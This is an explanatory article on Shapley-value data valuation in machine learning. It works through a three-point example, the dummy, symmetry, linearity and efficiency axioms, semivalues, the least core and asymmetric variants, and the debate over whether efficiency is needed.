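# The Shapley value's four axioms and the dispute over efficiency in data valuation

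## Data values and the Shapley formula

Data valuation scores each example in a machine-learning training set by how much it contributes to the finished model. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. Some of those emails improve the filter a good deal, many repeat what others already cover, and a few are mislabelled and make it worse. A data value measures this contribution, either for a single email or for everything that one person or organisation has supplied.

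The best-known way to compute such numbers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: dummy player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency. The disputed axiom is efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the performance with the full dataset minus the performance with no data. Many researchers hold that machine learning can do without it.

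### Players, coalitions and utility

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result. In data valuation, the players are the data points, and a coalition is any subset of them, from the empty set to the whole dataset. The utility function U assigns a number U(S) to every coalition S. A game is a set of players together with a utility function, and it doesn't require the players to make moves.

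For training data, U(S) usually means the test performance of a model trained only on S. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) splits the calculation into two steps. A training procedure turns S into a model, and a metric then scores that model on a fixed validation set of held-out examples. The metric might be accuracy, balanced accuracy (which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones), or negative loss, so that a lower loss means a higher utility.

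A data point therefore has no value on its own. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) name three things that determine every data value: the training set, the learning algorithm and the performance metric. Changing any of them can change the values. A patient's record might matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network. It might also help a model predict whether someone will develop heart disease but do little for a model that predicts the age of onset.

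The players can also be groups of examples, and the mathematics is the same. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, treat whole datasets as players, with the valuation of single points as the special case in which each owner brings exactly one. They have in mind cases such as online advertising, where several retailers each hold some of the data on what users browse and buy. Ghorbani and Zou used 22 British health centres as the players in one of their experiments.

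One more definition does most of the work. The marginal contribution of a point i to a coalition S is the change in utility when i joins:

U(S with i) − U(S)

A point's marginal contribution can be negative, as when a mislabelled email lowers the accuracy of the filter. A point also has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition of other points it could join, and they can differ widely. The simplest way to get a single value is to pick one of them. The leave-one-out value is the loss in performance from removing a point from the full dataset. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it can undervalue duplicates. Suppose a dataset holds two copies of a crucial example and the second copy adds nothing to the first. Removing either copy alone leaves performance unchanged, so both get a leave-one-out value of zero, although removing both would ruin the model.

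### A game with three data points

A training set of three points illustrates the differences. Utility is accuracy in percentage points above the baseline score obtained without any training data, so the empty coalition has utility 0. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses the same convention, which leaves all marginal contributions unchanged because it subtracts the same constant from every utility. U(12) denotes the utility of points 1 and 2 together, and so on.

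| Coalition | Utility |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| Point 1 | 30 |
| Point 2 | 20 |
| Point 3 | 10 |
| Points 1 and 2 | 36 |
| Points 1 and 3 | 32 |
| Points 2 and 3 | 40 |
| All three | 42 |

Point 1 has the highest utility alone, but it overlaps heavily with the others. Points 1 and 2 together have a utility of 36, well below the 50 obtained by adding their separate utilities. Points 2 and 3 complement each other, with utilities of 20 and 10 alone but 40 together.

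Point 1's contribution depends on which points are already in the coalition. It adds 30 to the empty coalition, 16 to point 2 (36 − 20), 22 to point 3 (32 − 10), and only 2 to the pair of points 2 and 3 (42 − 40). Correct calculations can therefore rank point 1 first, if each point is tested alone, or last, if leave-one-out values are used (2 for point 1, 10 for point 2 and 6 for point 3).

### The Shapley value in two forms

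The Shapley value uses all of these marginal contributions and averages them. The most intuitive way to write it is as a story about arrivals. Let the points join the training set one at a time, in random order, and credit each with the change in utility at the moment it arrives. A point's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n points there are n! orders, and writing P for the set of points that come before i in the order π, the formula is

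$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Three points can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to point 1 | Credit to point 2 | Credit to point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 30 | 10 |
| **Average** | **17** | **16** | **9** |

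The Shapley values are therefore 17, 16 and 9. Point 1 still has the highest value, but its lead over point 2 has shrunk from ten accuracy points to one, because the average includes the two orders in which point 1 is added last and improves accuracy very little.

The other form drops the orders and sorts the coalitions by size. For each size k from 0 to n − 1, take the average marginal contribution of point i over all coalitions of exactly k other points, and call it Δ(k). The Shapley value is the plain average of these n numbers:

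$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Delta_i(k)$$

| | Joining 0 points | Joining 1 point | Joining 2 points | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 30 | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Point 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Point 3 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 9 |

For example, the 19 for point 1 is the average of the 16 it adds to point 2 and the 22 it adds to point 3.

The two forms agree. In a random order, point i is equally likely to be in any position, so the number of points ahead of it is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to n − 1. Given that number, every set of predecessors of that size is equally likely. Averaging over orders is therefore the same as averaging within each size and then across sizes.

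*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) presents the arrival version alongside a third, equivalent formula, a single weighted sum over coalitions. It then derives variants of the Shapley value by making some arrival orders more likely than others. The ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order and to every coalition size.

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition has more weight when fewer others share its size. In the three-point game, the empty coalition has a weight of one third, while the two coalitions of size 1 share one third. With a thousand points, the empty coalition has a weight of one thousandth, as much as all the coalitions of 499 points combined, and the number of those coalitions has hundreds of digits. A point's Shapley value therefore depends heavily on what the point adds to very small coalitions, even though nobody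 would train a real model on so little data.

A theorem of Tamine and colleagues helps to show how much of a dataset's Shapley value comes from small coalitions. They assume that utility varies smoothly with the make-up of the pooled data, and that the other data owners are independent draws from one population. When a fixed dataset joins k others, its share of the pool and its marginal contribution then both shrink roughly as 1/k. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so averaging over sizes gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, divided by the number of owners, I. The dataset's value therefore falls off like (log I)/I, provided that the dataset differs from the population in some way that affects utility. For a thousand owners, the first 24 terms make up half of the sum, so about half of this leading part of the value comes from coalitions of two dozen owners or fewer.

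Computing Shapley values exactly requires the utility of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n data points. Each coalition normally needs its own training run, so thirty data points require more than a billion models. Researchers therefore estimate the values by averaging marginal contributions over randomly sampled orders or coalitions. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes both methods.

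### From game theory to training data

Shapley was a doctoral student at Princeton when he wrote up the value in a 1952 paper for the RAND Corporation. It appeared in print in 1953 as *A Value for n-Person Games*. In a memorial essay, *Lloyd Shapley*, the economist Alvin Roth (2016) writes that the value was meant to summarise "how valuable it is to play the game from each position". An early application was voting, where a member's power depends on how often that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

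*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) has players arrive in random order and defines the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It applies this definition to a landlord whose peasants work a cornfield and to traders who own single gloves. In the glove market, a matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two traders hold right-hand gloves and one holds a left-hand glove. Each right-hand trader completes a pair only by arriving second, right after the left-hand trader, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each right-hand glove is therefore worth about 17 cents, and the left-hand glove about 67 cents.

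The two right-hand gloves are in the same position as the duplicate training examples above. Leave-one-out would value each of them at zero. Shapley notes that a competitive market would do the same, because the oversupplied good would sell for nothing. The Shapley value gives each of their owners a positive share because either glove can be spared, but not both.

These examples rest on Shapley's explicit assumption that the players measure utility on one scale and can transfer it freely within a coalition, as they can with money. Training data does not obviously fit this assumption. A test score is a number on one scale, but nobody can transfer points of accuracy to someone else unless a buyer puts a price on them.

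In 2019, two papers, one by Ghorbani and Zou and the other by Jia and colleagues, applied the Shapley value to training data. Others had already used it to study the pricing of personal data but, according to Jia and colleagues, only in stylised models whose utility functions were simple enough to give a closed formula. In the 2019 papers, U is the test performance of a trained model. No closed formula exists in that case, and both groups put much of their effort into estimation.

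Jia and colleagues were building a system with a large American hospital in which patients would submit parts of their medical records to a "data market", analysts would pay to train models on the records, and the payment would have to be divided among the patients. Their formal problem is therefore to divide the utility of the entire dataset among its contributors. Ghorbani and Zou, who named their measure Data Shapley, also began with fair compensation, but most of their experiments concern data quality, specifically which examples help or hurt a model.

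### What people do with data values

Data values have three common uses in the literature, one of which is finding bad data. A mislabelled example tends to lower the accuracy of models trained on it, so its value should be low, and someone who checks the dataset from the lowest value upwards should find the mistakes early. Ghorbani and Zou tested this by deliberately mislabelling some of the examples in datasets of spam emails, flower photographs and pictures of clothing. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) calls detecting wrong labels an important application of data valuation, but adds that a mislabelled example can be irrelevant to the model, in which case checking it by hand wastes effort.

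Data values are also used to choose training data when there is too much to train on or when each new example costs money. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) examines the usual method, top-m selection, which keeps the m points with the highest values and trains on those. Ghorbani and Zou extended the idea to data not yet in the training set. They could add patients from a pool of 2,000 to the training set of a disease-prediction model, at a cost, so they trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's record and used its predictions to decide whom to add first.

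The remaining use is paying contributors, as in the hospital's data market. Here the size of each value matters as well as its rank, because someone has to convert it into money. Ghorbani and Zou's framework leaves out privacy and people's personal ties to their data, and they do not propose paying people exactly what the formula gives. They think Data Shapley is more useful for the quantitative insight it provides.

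## The dummy player, symmetry and linearity axioms

Leave-one-out values and Shapley values both come from marginal contributions, and endless other rules could do the same. Axioms narrow the choice. Write φᵢ(U) for the value that a rule gives to point i when the utility function is U. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, state three of the four Shapley axioms in this form:

- Dummy player: if U(S with i) = U(S) + c for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(U) = c.
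- Symmetry: if U(S with i) = U(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(U) = φⱼ(U).
- Linearity: for any utility functions U and V and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(aU + bV) = aφᵢ(U) + bφᵢ(V).

### Adding nothing and always adding c

Many papers use a weaker version of the dummy player axiom that covers only the case c = 0, so a point that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. Ghorbani and Zou use this null-player version, as do Tamine and colleagues. Papers don't use the names consistently, though. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, use "null player" for the general version with c.

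Doubling every Shapley value shows the difference between the two forms. Suppose a fourth data point joins the three-point game and raises accuracy by 5 points whichever coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is 5, so the doubled rule gives it 10, which violates the dummy-player form. The doubled rule still satisfies the null-player form, because a data point that adds nothing gets 0, and it also satisfies symmetry and linearity. The dummy-player form therefore fixes the scale, so a value of 5 means 5 points of accuracy.

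If efficiency is also on the list, either form of the axiom will do, because efficiency already excludes the doubled rule. Without efficiency, the choice matters. Ghorbani and Zou list the null-player form, symmetry and additivity (values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the values), and mistakenly state that any rule with all three must be the Shapley value times a constant. Leave-one-out is a counterexample. It gives a null player zero, gives two interchangeable points the same value, and is additive. Yet its values in the three-point game are 2, 10 and 6, which are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values, 17, 16 and 9. Kwon and Zou correctly count leave-one-out among the semivalues, the rules that satisfy all three axioms.

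Real training data seldom meets the condition of this axiom in either form. A point's contribution is rarely constant, since an extra example usually helps less as the dataset grows. Even null players are hard to find. For example, a classifier might give each test image the label of the most similar training image. A training image that resembles nothing in the test set has no effect when the full dataset is present. In a coalition of one, however, it is the most similar image by default, so every test image gets its label. Unless the resulting accuracy equals the baseline, the training image is not a null player, and its Shapley value need not be 0. A point that is not a null player can also have a value of 0, because its gains in some coalitions cancel its losses in others.

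### Symmetry and exact copies

Under symmetry, a point's value depends only on what it contributes to the model, not on its owner, cost or collection date. Kwon and Zou express this as a rule that permuting the points' names permutes their values in the same way. Two exact copies must have equal values, because swapping one for the other never changes the training set.

Copied data points also cause problems for the symmetry axiom. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of point 1 to the three-point game, and the copy contributes no value to any coalition that already contains the original.

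| | Shapley value before | Shapley value after |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 17 | 10.8 |
| Copy of point 1 | – | 10.8 |
| Point 2 | 16 | 13.2 |
| Point 3 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Total | 42 | 42 |

The copy has not improved the model. If the owner of point 1 made it, that owner's total has risen from 17 to 21.7, with the increase taken from the other two owners. If a stranger made it, the owner of point 1 has lost more than a third of the original value. This happens because the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the copy arrives before the original, and in those orders the copy is credited with information that the original would have supplied. Symmetry alone does not cause this, since it requires only that the two copies receive equal values, and leave-one-out satisfies it by giving both 0.

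Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, consider a firm that packages other people's data. The firm duplicates the whole dataset and trains a model on the original and the copy together. If training minimises the average loss, the copy doesn't change the model, yet the Shapley value gives the firm half of the total value. They consider this unfair to the people who created the data.

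### What replaces symmetry

Their alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts the data into ordered classes, such as originals followed by augmented examples, or January's data followed by February's. It then averages marginal contributions only over arrival orders that respect the classes. If the copy is in a later class, points 1, 2 and 3 in the table above return to 17, 16 and 9, and the copy gets 0.

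This leaves the total fully divided. In any single arrival order the credits add up to the utility of the full dataset minus that of the empty set, so an average over any selection of orders does too. When points within a class have equal weights, the total for class k is exactly what the class adds to the earlier ones:

$$\sum_{i\in S_k}\phi_i = U(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_k)-U(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{k-1})$$

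Zheng and colleagues keep efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but replace symmetry with an axiom about mutually dependent points. Two points are mutually dependent if neither adds anything without the other. They share credit in proportion to weights chosen beforehand if they belong to the same class; otherwise, the point in the earlier class gets 0.

That last clause can hurt the people the rule should protect. Suppose a set of medical scans is useless until a company annotates it, and the annotated scans raise accuracy by 30 points. If the scans are in the first class and the annotations in the second, the company gets 30 points and the patients get 0, whereas the ordinary Shapley value gives each side 15. Restricting the order protects original data against copying, but it can leave nothing for original data that needs work to be useful.

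*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to markets for trained models, where contributors may sell services as well as data. It uses records of how the model was built to place contributions in ordered groups, and tests each contribution only with all the earlier groups in place. Efficiency still covers the whole total and linearity stays, but symmetry now applies only within a group. The null-player axiom keeps its name but now gives a contribution 0 if it adds nothing in the contexts that the pipeline allows, even if it might have added something in others. An exact copy can therefore count as a null player, because it is always tested with its source already in place.

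There is a good case for this when the forbidden contexts make no sense. Suppose a dataset raises accuracy by 20 points and a service that audits its labels raises it by another 4. To calculate ordinary Shapley values, someone has to decide how much the audit would add with no data to audit. If that value is zero, the data gets 22 points and the audit gets 2. The restricted rule doesn't use that value, and gives the data 20 and the audit 4.

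Asymmetric Data Shapley is harder to accept in another case. Two contributors supply identical examples, but the broker uses one batch in the first stage of training, where it adds 5 units, and the other in the second, where it adds 1. Under Asymmetric Data Shapley, the first contributor receives 5 and the second receives 1. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each would receive 3 if the second batch would also have added 5 to the untrained model. If the broker chose the schedule, the second contributor has a reasonable complaint.

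Zheng and colleagues also simulated 100 markets for this later version. Under the ordinary Shapley value, one round of exact copying cut the original data's share to a half, and a second round cut it to a third, as the algebra requires. They also tested useful derived data, in the form of extra examples of an under-represented class. These examples improved the model on average, but the ordinary Shapley value gave them almost nothing and credited most of the gain to the original data. Asymmetric Data Shapley credits them with the full improvement by definition, so the simulation shows how much the two rules differ but not which is fairer.

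*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* drops the requirement that the data fall into neat layers. It accepts any network of who derived data from whom, as long as there are no loops, and adds a weight for each point that makes the point likely to arrive later. It keeps efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Several conditions take the place of symmetry:

- If adding data never lowers utility, no value is negative.
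- If utility appears only once a certain set of points is complete, a point gets nothing when another point in that set comes after it in the network.
- Where the network leaves the order open, the weights determine the odds, and equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely.

The second condition has the same consequence for the medical scans as before.

In the paper's main experiment, eight providers each supplied 100 images of handwritten digits. One held originals, several derived new images from them, a "copier" reused other providers' images, and a "poisoner" did the same but randomly changed the labels. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier positive credit, but its value could turn negative when the calculation took the network into account. Giving the copier and the poisoner heavier weights lowered their values further, though this result is weak evidence because the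 researchers chose the weights to penalise those providers.

The network is also an assumption. In a separate test on the features of an income dataset, most changes to a single link shifted the values by less than 5%, but changes to a few links had a large effect. Someone who sells copied data has a motive to register it first, and a rule that relies on the records would then treat the copy as the source. Symmetry is therefore safer when nobody can verify the history.

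### Linearity across test points

A spam filter's accuracy on 1,000 test emails is the average of 1,000 utilities, one per email, each equal to 1 if the filter classifies that email correctly and 0 if it does not. By linearity, a training email's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual test emails. Ghorbani and Zou justify the axiom this way.

This property lets someone who stores the separate values work out later which training emails matter for catching phishing, or give phishing twice the weight, without training any more models. The separate values also help to explain a total near zero, since the email may do nothing or may help with half of the test set and hurt the other half. The shortcut works only when the metric is a sum or average over test items. It fails for the F1 score, a ratio that combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with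 the share of spam that the filter flags.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, doubt that linearity is necessary. They argue that if the purpose is to value data for the whole test set, one can define a single game for that set from the start, and then there is nothing to add up. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, who repeated their experiments, agree. The argument works for a buyer with one fixed test but less well for one who cares about several groups of users, because without linearity a contributor's payment can depend on whether the buyer runs one large test or several small ones.

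Another complaint is that a sum of values hides how points complement each other. In the three-point game, points 2 and 3 reach 40 together although their values add up to 25, while points 1 and 2 reach only 36 with values that add up to 33. The individual values of 17, 16 and 9 don't show that points 2 and 3 make the better pair. But any rule that gives each point a single number has this problem. Yan and Procaccia acknowledge that their own alternative shares it, and they trace it to the way the game is set up.

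Linearity has its own drawback. Together with the dummy player axiom, it requires a rule to use a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that cannot depend on the game. The average can then hide serious harm in a few important coalitions.

Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, constructed a game in which harmful players have positive Shapley values. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two harmful players add 5 each. There is also a bonus of 60 if all four useful players are present and neither harmful player is. The useful players are worth 100 alone but only 50 with the harmful pair. Each harmful player still has a Shapley value of +3, because it removes the bonus only when it joins immediately after all four useful players. This happens in one order out of 30, so the average loss is 2, which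 leaves 5 − 2 = 3. Leave-one-out does even worse, giving each harmful player +5, because when one is removed the other still blocks the bonus.

It is unclear how common such cases are in training data. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) found related effects in image classifiers, but the players were parts of an image, such as a misleading coloured marker, rather than training examples.

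### The least core

Yan and Procaccia's alternative is the least core, which keeps the total and aims to give every group at least what it could achieve alone. That is often impossible, so the least core makes the largest shortfall as small as it can. With xᵢ for the value of point i, N for the full dataset and U(empty) = 0, it solves:

$$\min e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=U(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i+e\ge U(S)\ \text{ for every } S$$

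In the three-point game, point 1 reaches 30 alone and points 2 and 3 reach 40 as a pair, but there are only 42 units to share. The combined shortfall is at least 28, and the least core splits it evenly. Point 1 gets 16 and the pair gets 26, so each side is 14 short. (The Shapley values leave the pair 15 short.)

Points 2 and 3 share 26, and the largest shortfall stays at 14 as long as point 2 gets between 6 and 24. The least core usually contains more than one solution, and Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which they call the egalitarian least core. Here it gives 13 to both point 2 and point 3. This is odd because point 2 is worth more than point 3 both alone (20 against 10) and alongside point 1 (36 against 32).

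The egalitarian least core satisfies every Shapley axiom except linearity, so it keeps efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. In exchange, it provides stability against groups leaving, which Yan and Procaccia consider essential if the values are used as payments, because a group of sellers who could earn more by themselves has a reason to withdraw. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) likewise interprets the values as the prices a buyer must pay to keep the data available.

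In the game with two harmful players, the egalitarian least core gives each of them −10. But other least core solutions can give them unequal values. Kera and colleagues report that a standard solver that could return any solution gave one +5 and the other −25.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado question whether stability matters in machine learning. They also note that data values are hard to use as payments in practice, because most of them cluster around zero and random variation in training can reorder them from one run to the next. The three-point game suggests another difficulty, which is that when data points overlap, groups can often achieve more separately than there is to share, so some group has a reason to leave even under the best allocation.

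Experiments comparing the least core with the Shapley value have given mixed results. Yan and Procaccia ranked the training points, removed the most valuable ones 5% at a time, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The least core did clearly better than the Shapley estimates on synthetic data and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish. In the repeat study, it was again better at finding the most valuable points, though by only about half a percentage point of accuracy on the photographs. A Shapley method's detection rate for mislabelled emails was about 50% higher. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* found that the least core did better on some datasets and the Shapley value did better on another.

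These comparisons are also weaker evidence about the axioms than they seem, because Yan and Procaccia were largely comparing rough estimates. They allowed each method at most 50,000 utility evaluations, while one of the Shapley methods needed about 2.2 million to converge on the synthetic data.

### Why efficiency attracts more criticism

Wang and Jia write that efficiency "receives more controversy than the other three" axioms. They explain that utility in machine learning is often not directly related to money and that many applications use only the ranking of the data points. Kwon and Zou add that requiring the values to have a particular sum may be neither sensible nor possible to verify in practice. The other three axioms make sense even when there is nothing to divide. Someone looking for bad labels still wants useless points to score zero, interchangeable points to tie, and a point's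 score on a whole test set to agree with its scores on the parts.

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential because multiplying every Shapley value by a positive constant changes the sum but not the order. The same multiplication also breaks the dummy player axiom in the stronger form they keep. If only the order matters, the null-player form would be enough. The stronger form is worth keeping because it lets people read a value in points of accuracy, even without a fixed total.

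Objections to symmetry and linearity come mostly from people designing payments. Asymmetric Data Shapley is for markets in which some sellers build on the work of others, and Yan and Procaccia want payments that give sellers no reason to leave. Both proposals keep efficiency, so the full total is still divided, whereas Kwon and Zou drop efficiency but keep symmetry and linearity.

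## The efficiency axiom and how it fixes the weights

The fourth Shapley axiom, efficiency, concerns the sum of the values. For every utility function U on the full dataset N, it requires

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(U)=U(N)-U(\emptyset)$$

The name "efficiency" comes from economics, where an allocation is inefficient if it leaves part of the proceeds undistributed. Jia and colleagues call the axiom group rationality, because a rational group would expect to share out everything it produced. The Shapley value satisfies it because the credits in every arrival order add up to the total the group produced.

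The efficiency axiom is restrictive because it must hold for every utility function. Many rules give the right total in one game, but the Shapley value is the only semivalue that does so in every game. The requirement therefore fixes the weight on every coalition, including the many whose utility doesn't appear in the efficiency equation.

### The baseline

Papers often write U(N) alone on the right-hand side. That is correct if U(∅) = 0, which Jia and colleagues and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* assume explicitly. Kwon and Zou define U(∅) as the performance of the best constant predictor, a model that gives the same answer for every example, but they don't subtract it. On a test set divided evenly between two classes, a constant predictor is right half the time. If training raises accuracy to 90%, the Shapley formula distributes 40 percentage points, not the full 90 of U(N).

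Efficiency can also contradict the null-player axiom if the baseline U(∅) is not subtracted. Suppose the training data is useless and every coalition, including the empty one, scores 50%. Every point is then a null player and gets 0, so the values cannot sum to 50%. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) subtracts U(∅), which makes both sides of the efficiency equation 0.

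Every Shapley value depends on what the model does without any training data, which someone has to decide. Suppose the developer of the three-point game finds a better fallback rule that scores 6 higher, while the other seven utilities stay the same. Each data point now adds 6 less to the score when it arrives first. It arrives first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value falls by 2. The values become 15, 14 and 7, which sum to 36, and the gaps between them do not change.

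*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) uses a version of efficiency that holds only on average. It defines a point's value as its average Shapley value over datasets of size m that contain the point and are otherwise drawn at random from its population. The expected value of a randomly drawn point is then 1/m of the expected gain from training on m random points. For a single dataset, the points' values can add up to more or less than the dataset's utility.

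### The semivalue theorem

Without efficiency, the remaining axioms leave a whole family of rules. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, which appeared in a journal in 1981, worked out what these rules look like. For a fixed set of n players, every semivalue has the form

$$\phi_i(U)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(|S|)\,\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$$

where

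$$p(s)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}p(s)=1$$

Here p(s) is the weight on each coalition of size s. Conversely, any weights that meet the two conditions give a semivalue, and different weights give different semivalues.

Linearity requires a player's value to be a weighted sum of coalition utilities. The null-player axiom reduces this to a weighted sum of the player's marginal contributions, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on coalition size. The weights sum to 1 because a dummy player that adds c to every coalition it joins must receive c.

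A point can join (n−1 choose s) different coalitions of size s, so the combined weight on that size is

$$q(s)=\binom{n-1}{s}p(s)$$

These are the size weights, and they give a shorter way to write any semivalue. With Δᵢ(s) again standing for point i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of size s,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}q(s)\,\Delta_i(s)$$

Machine learning papers often omit the condition p(s) ≥ 0. Wang and Jia credit the theorem to Dubey and colleagues but allow the weights to be any real numbers with the right sum, as do Kwon and Zou. Their version is correct for the three axioms they list, the same three as in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025). Dubey and colleagues add a fourth axiom, monotonicity, under which no player's value is negative if adding players never lowers utility. *DeRDaVa* (2023), which deals with data that may later be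 deleted, also lists four semivalue axioms.

Monotonicity excludes rules such as the one with size weights of 1, 1 and −1 for three data points. These weights sum to 1, so the rule satisfies the dummy player, symmetry and linearity axioms. Suppose that accuracy rises only when the model has all three points, and that it then rises by 30. Each point's only non-zero marginal contribution is the 30 it adds to the other two, so the rule gives each point −30, although none of them ever lowers accuracy.

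Dubey and colleagues also asked which semivalues work for datasets of every size. They wanted the values to stay the same when a null player joins the game. Not every set of size weights allows this. For example, a rule that counts only what a point adds to one other point gives point 1 in the three-point game a value of 19. After a null player joins, point 1 has three single points to join instead of two, and its average contribution rises to 22.7.

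Each semivalue that passes this test is the expected amount that point i adds to the result when it joins a random coalition of the other data points. To form the coalition, we draw a number t between 0 and 1 from some probability distribution and include each of the other points independently with probability t. Each distribution of t gives a different semivalue. If t is always 1, the coalition contains all the other points, which gives the leave-one-out value. If t is always one half, every coalition is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value uses a uniform distribution, and Beta Shapley uses a Beta distribution.

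### Solving for the Shapley weights

Efficiency picks one set of weights from this family, and elementary algebra shows which. Add up the values of all n points and collect the terms that contain the utility of one particular coalition T, of size s, where 0 < s < n. U(T) appears with a plus sign whenever one of the s members of T joins the others, each time with weight p(s−1). It appears with a minus sign whenever one of the n−s points outside T joins it, each time with weight p(s). Its overall coefficient in the sum of the values is therefore

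$$s\,p(s-1)-(n-s)\,p(s)$$

Efficiency says that the sum is U(N) − U(∅), in which U(T) does not appear. Its coefficient must be zero, or changing U(T) alone would change the sum. U(N) appears once for each point, always with a plus sign and weight p(n−1), and its coefficient must be 1. This gives the conditions

$$s\,p(s-1)=(n-s)\,p(s)\quad\text{for }0<s<n,\qquad n\,p(n-1)=1$$

The last equation gives p(n−1) = 1/n, and the others give the remaining weights one at a time, from the largest coalitions to the smallest. The solution is

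$$p(s)=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{s}}$$

Multiplying p(s) by the number of coalitions of size s gives q(s) = 1/n for every size. The condition for each T is equivalent to q(s−1) = q(s), so efficiency requires neighbouring sizes to have equal weight. The coefficient of U(∅) is −n·p(0), which equals −1, as required.

In the three-point game, points 1 and 2 together have a utility of 36. In the Shapley value, this utility counts toward points 1 and 2 with weight 1/6 each and against point 3 with weight 1/3, so it cancels when the three values are added. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition a weight of 1/4, so the same utility is added twice and subtracted once, which leaves a quarter of it in the sum.

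The derivation never uses the condition that weights are non-negative, so the Shapley value is still unique in the machine-learning papers that omit this condition. The derivation does need the null-player axiom, because without it a value need not be a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Another rule could start with each point's utility alone and adjust all the values equally so that they add up to the total utility. In the three-point game, the utilities alone add up to 60, which is 18 too many, so the rule subtracts 6 from each and the values are 24, 14 and 4. This rule is efficient, symmetric and linear. But if a null player joined the game, the rule would subtract a quarter of the 18 from each player's utility alone, and the null player would get −4.5 instead of the 0 that the axiom requires.

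### Four semivalues compared

The table applies four semivalues to the three-point game. "Singletons only" counts what each data point achieves alone.

| | Size weights (joining 0, 1, 2 points) | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 17 | 16 | 9 | 42 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 17.5 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 43.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
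| Singletons only | 1, 0, 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the utility of the full dataset. The leave-one-out values sum to less because the points overlap, so removing any one of them lowers the utility only a little. The singletons-only values sum to more because they count the overlapping information once for each point that supplies it.

The Banzhaf values are all 0.5 higher than the Shapley values. In any game with three points, the two rules differ by the same amount for every point, so they always agree on the ranking. This is no longer true with four points. The general formula for the difference between two values shows why:

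$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\left[p(|S|)+p(|S|+1)\right]\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})\right]$$

With three points, the sum p(s) + p(s+1) is one half at both sizes under both the Shapley and Banzhaf rules. With four points, the sum is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 at the three successive sizes under Shapley, but 1/4 at every size under Banzhaf.

Neither U(N) nor U(∅) appears in this formula, because every coalition in it contains exactly one of the two points. If the accuracy of the full model in the three-point game rose from 42 to 60 and nothing else changed, each Shapley value would rise by 6 and the gaps between them would stay the same. The total therefore sets only the general level of the values. But the efficiency axiom has to hold in every game, so it also fixes the weights on all the smaller coalitions, and those weights can affect the ranking.

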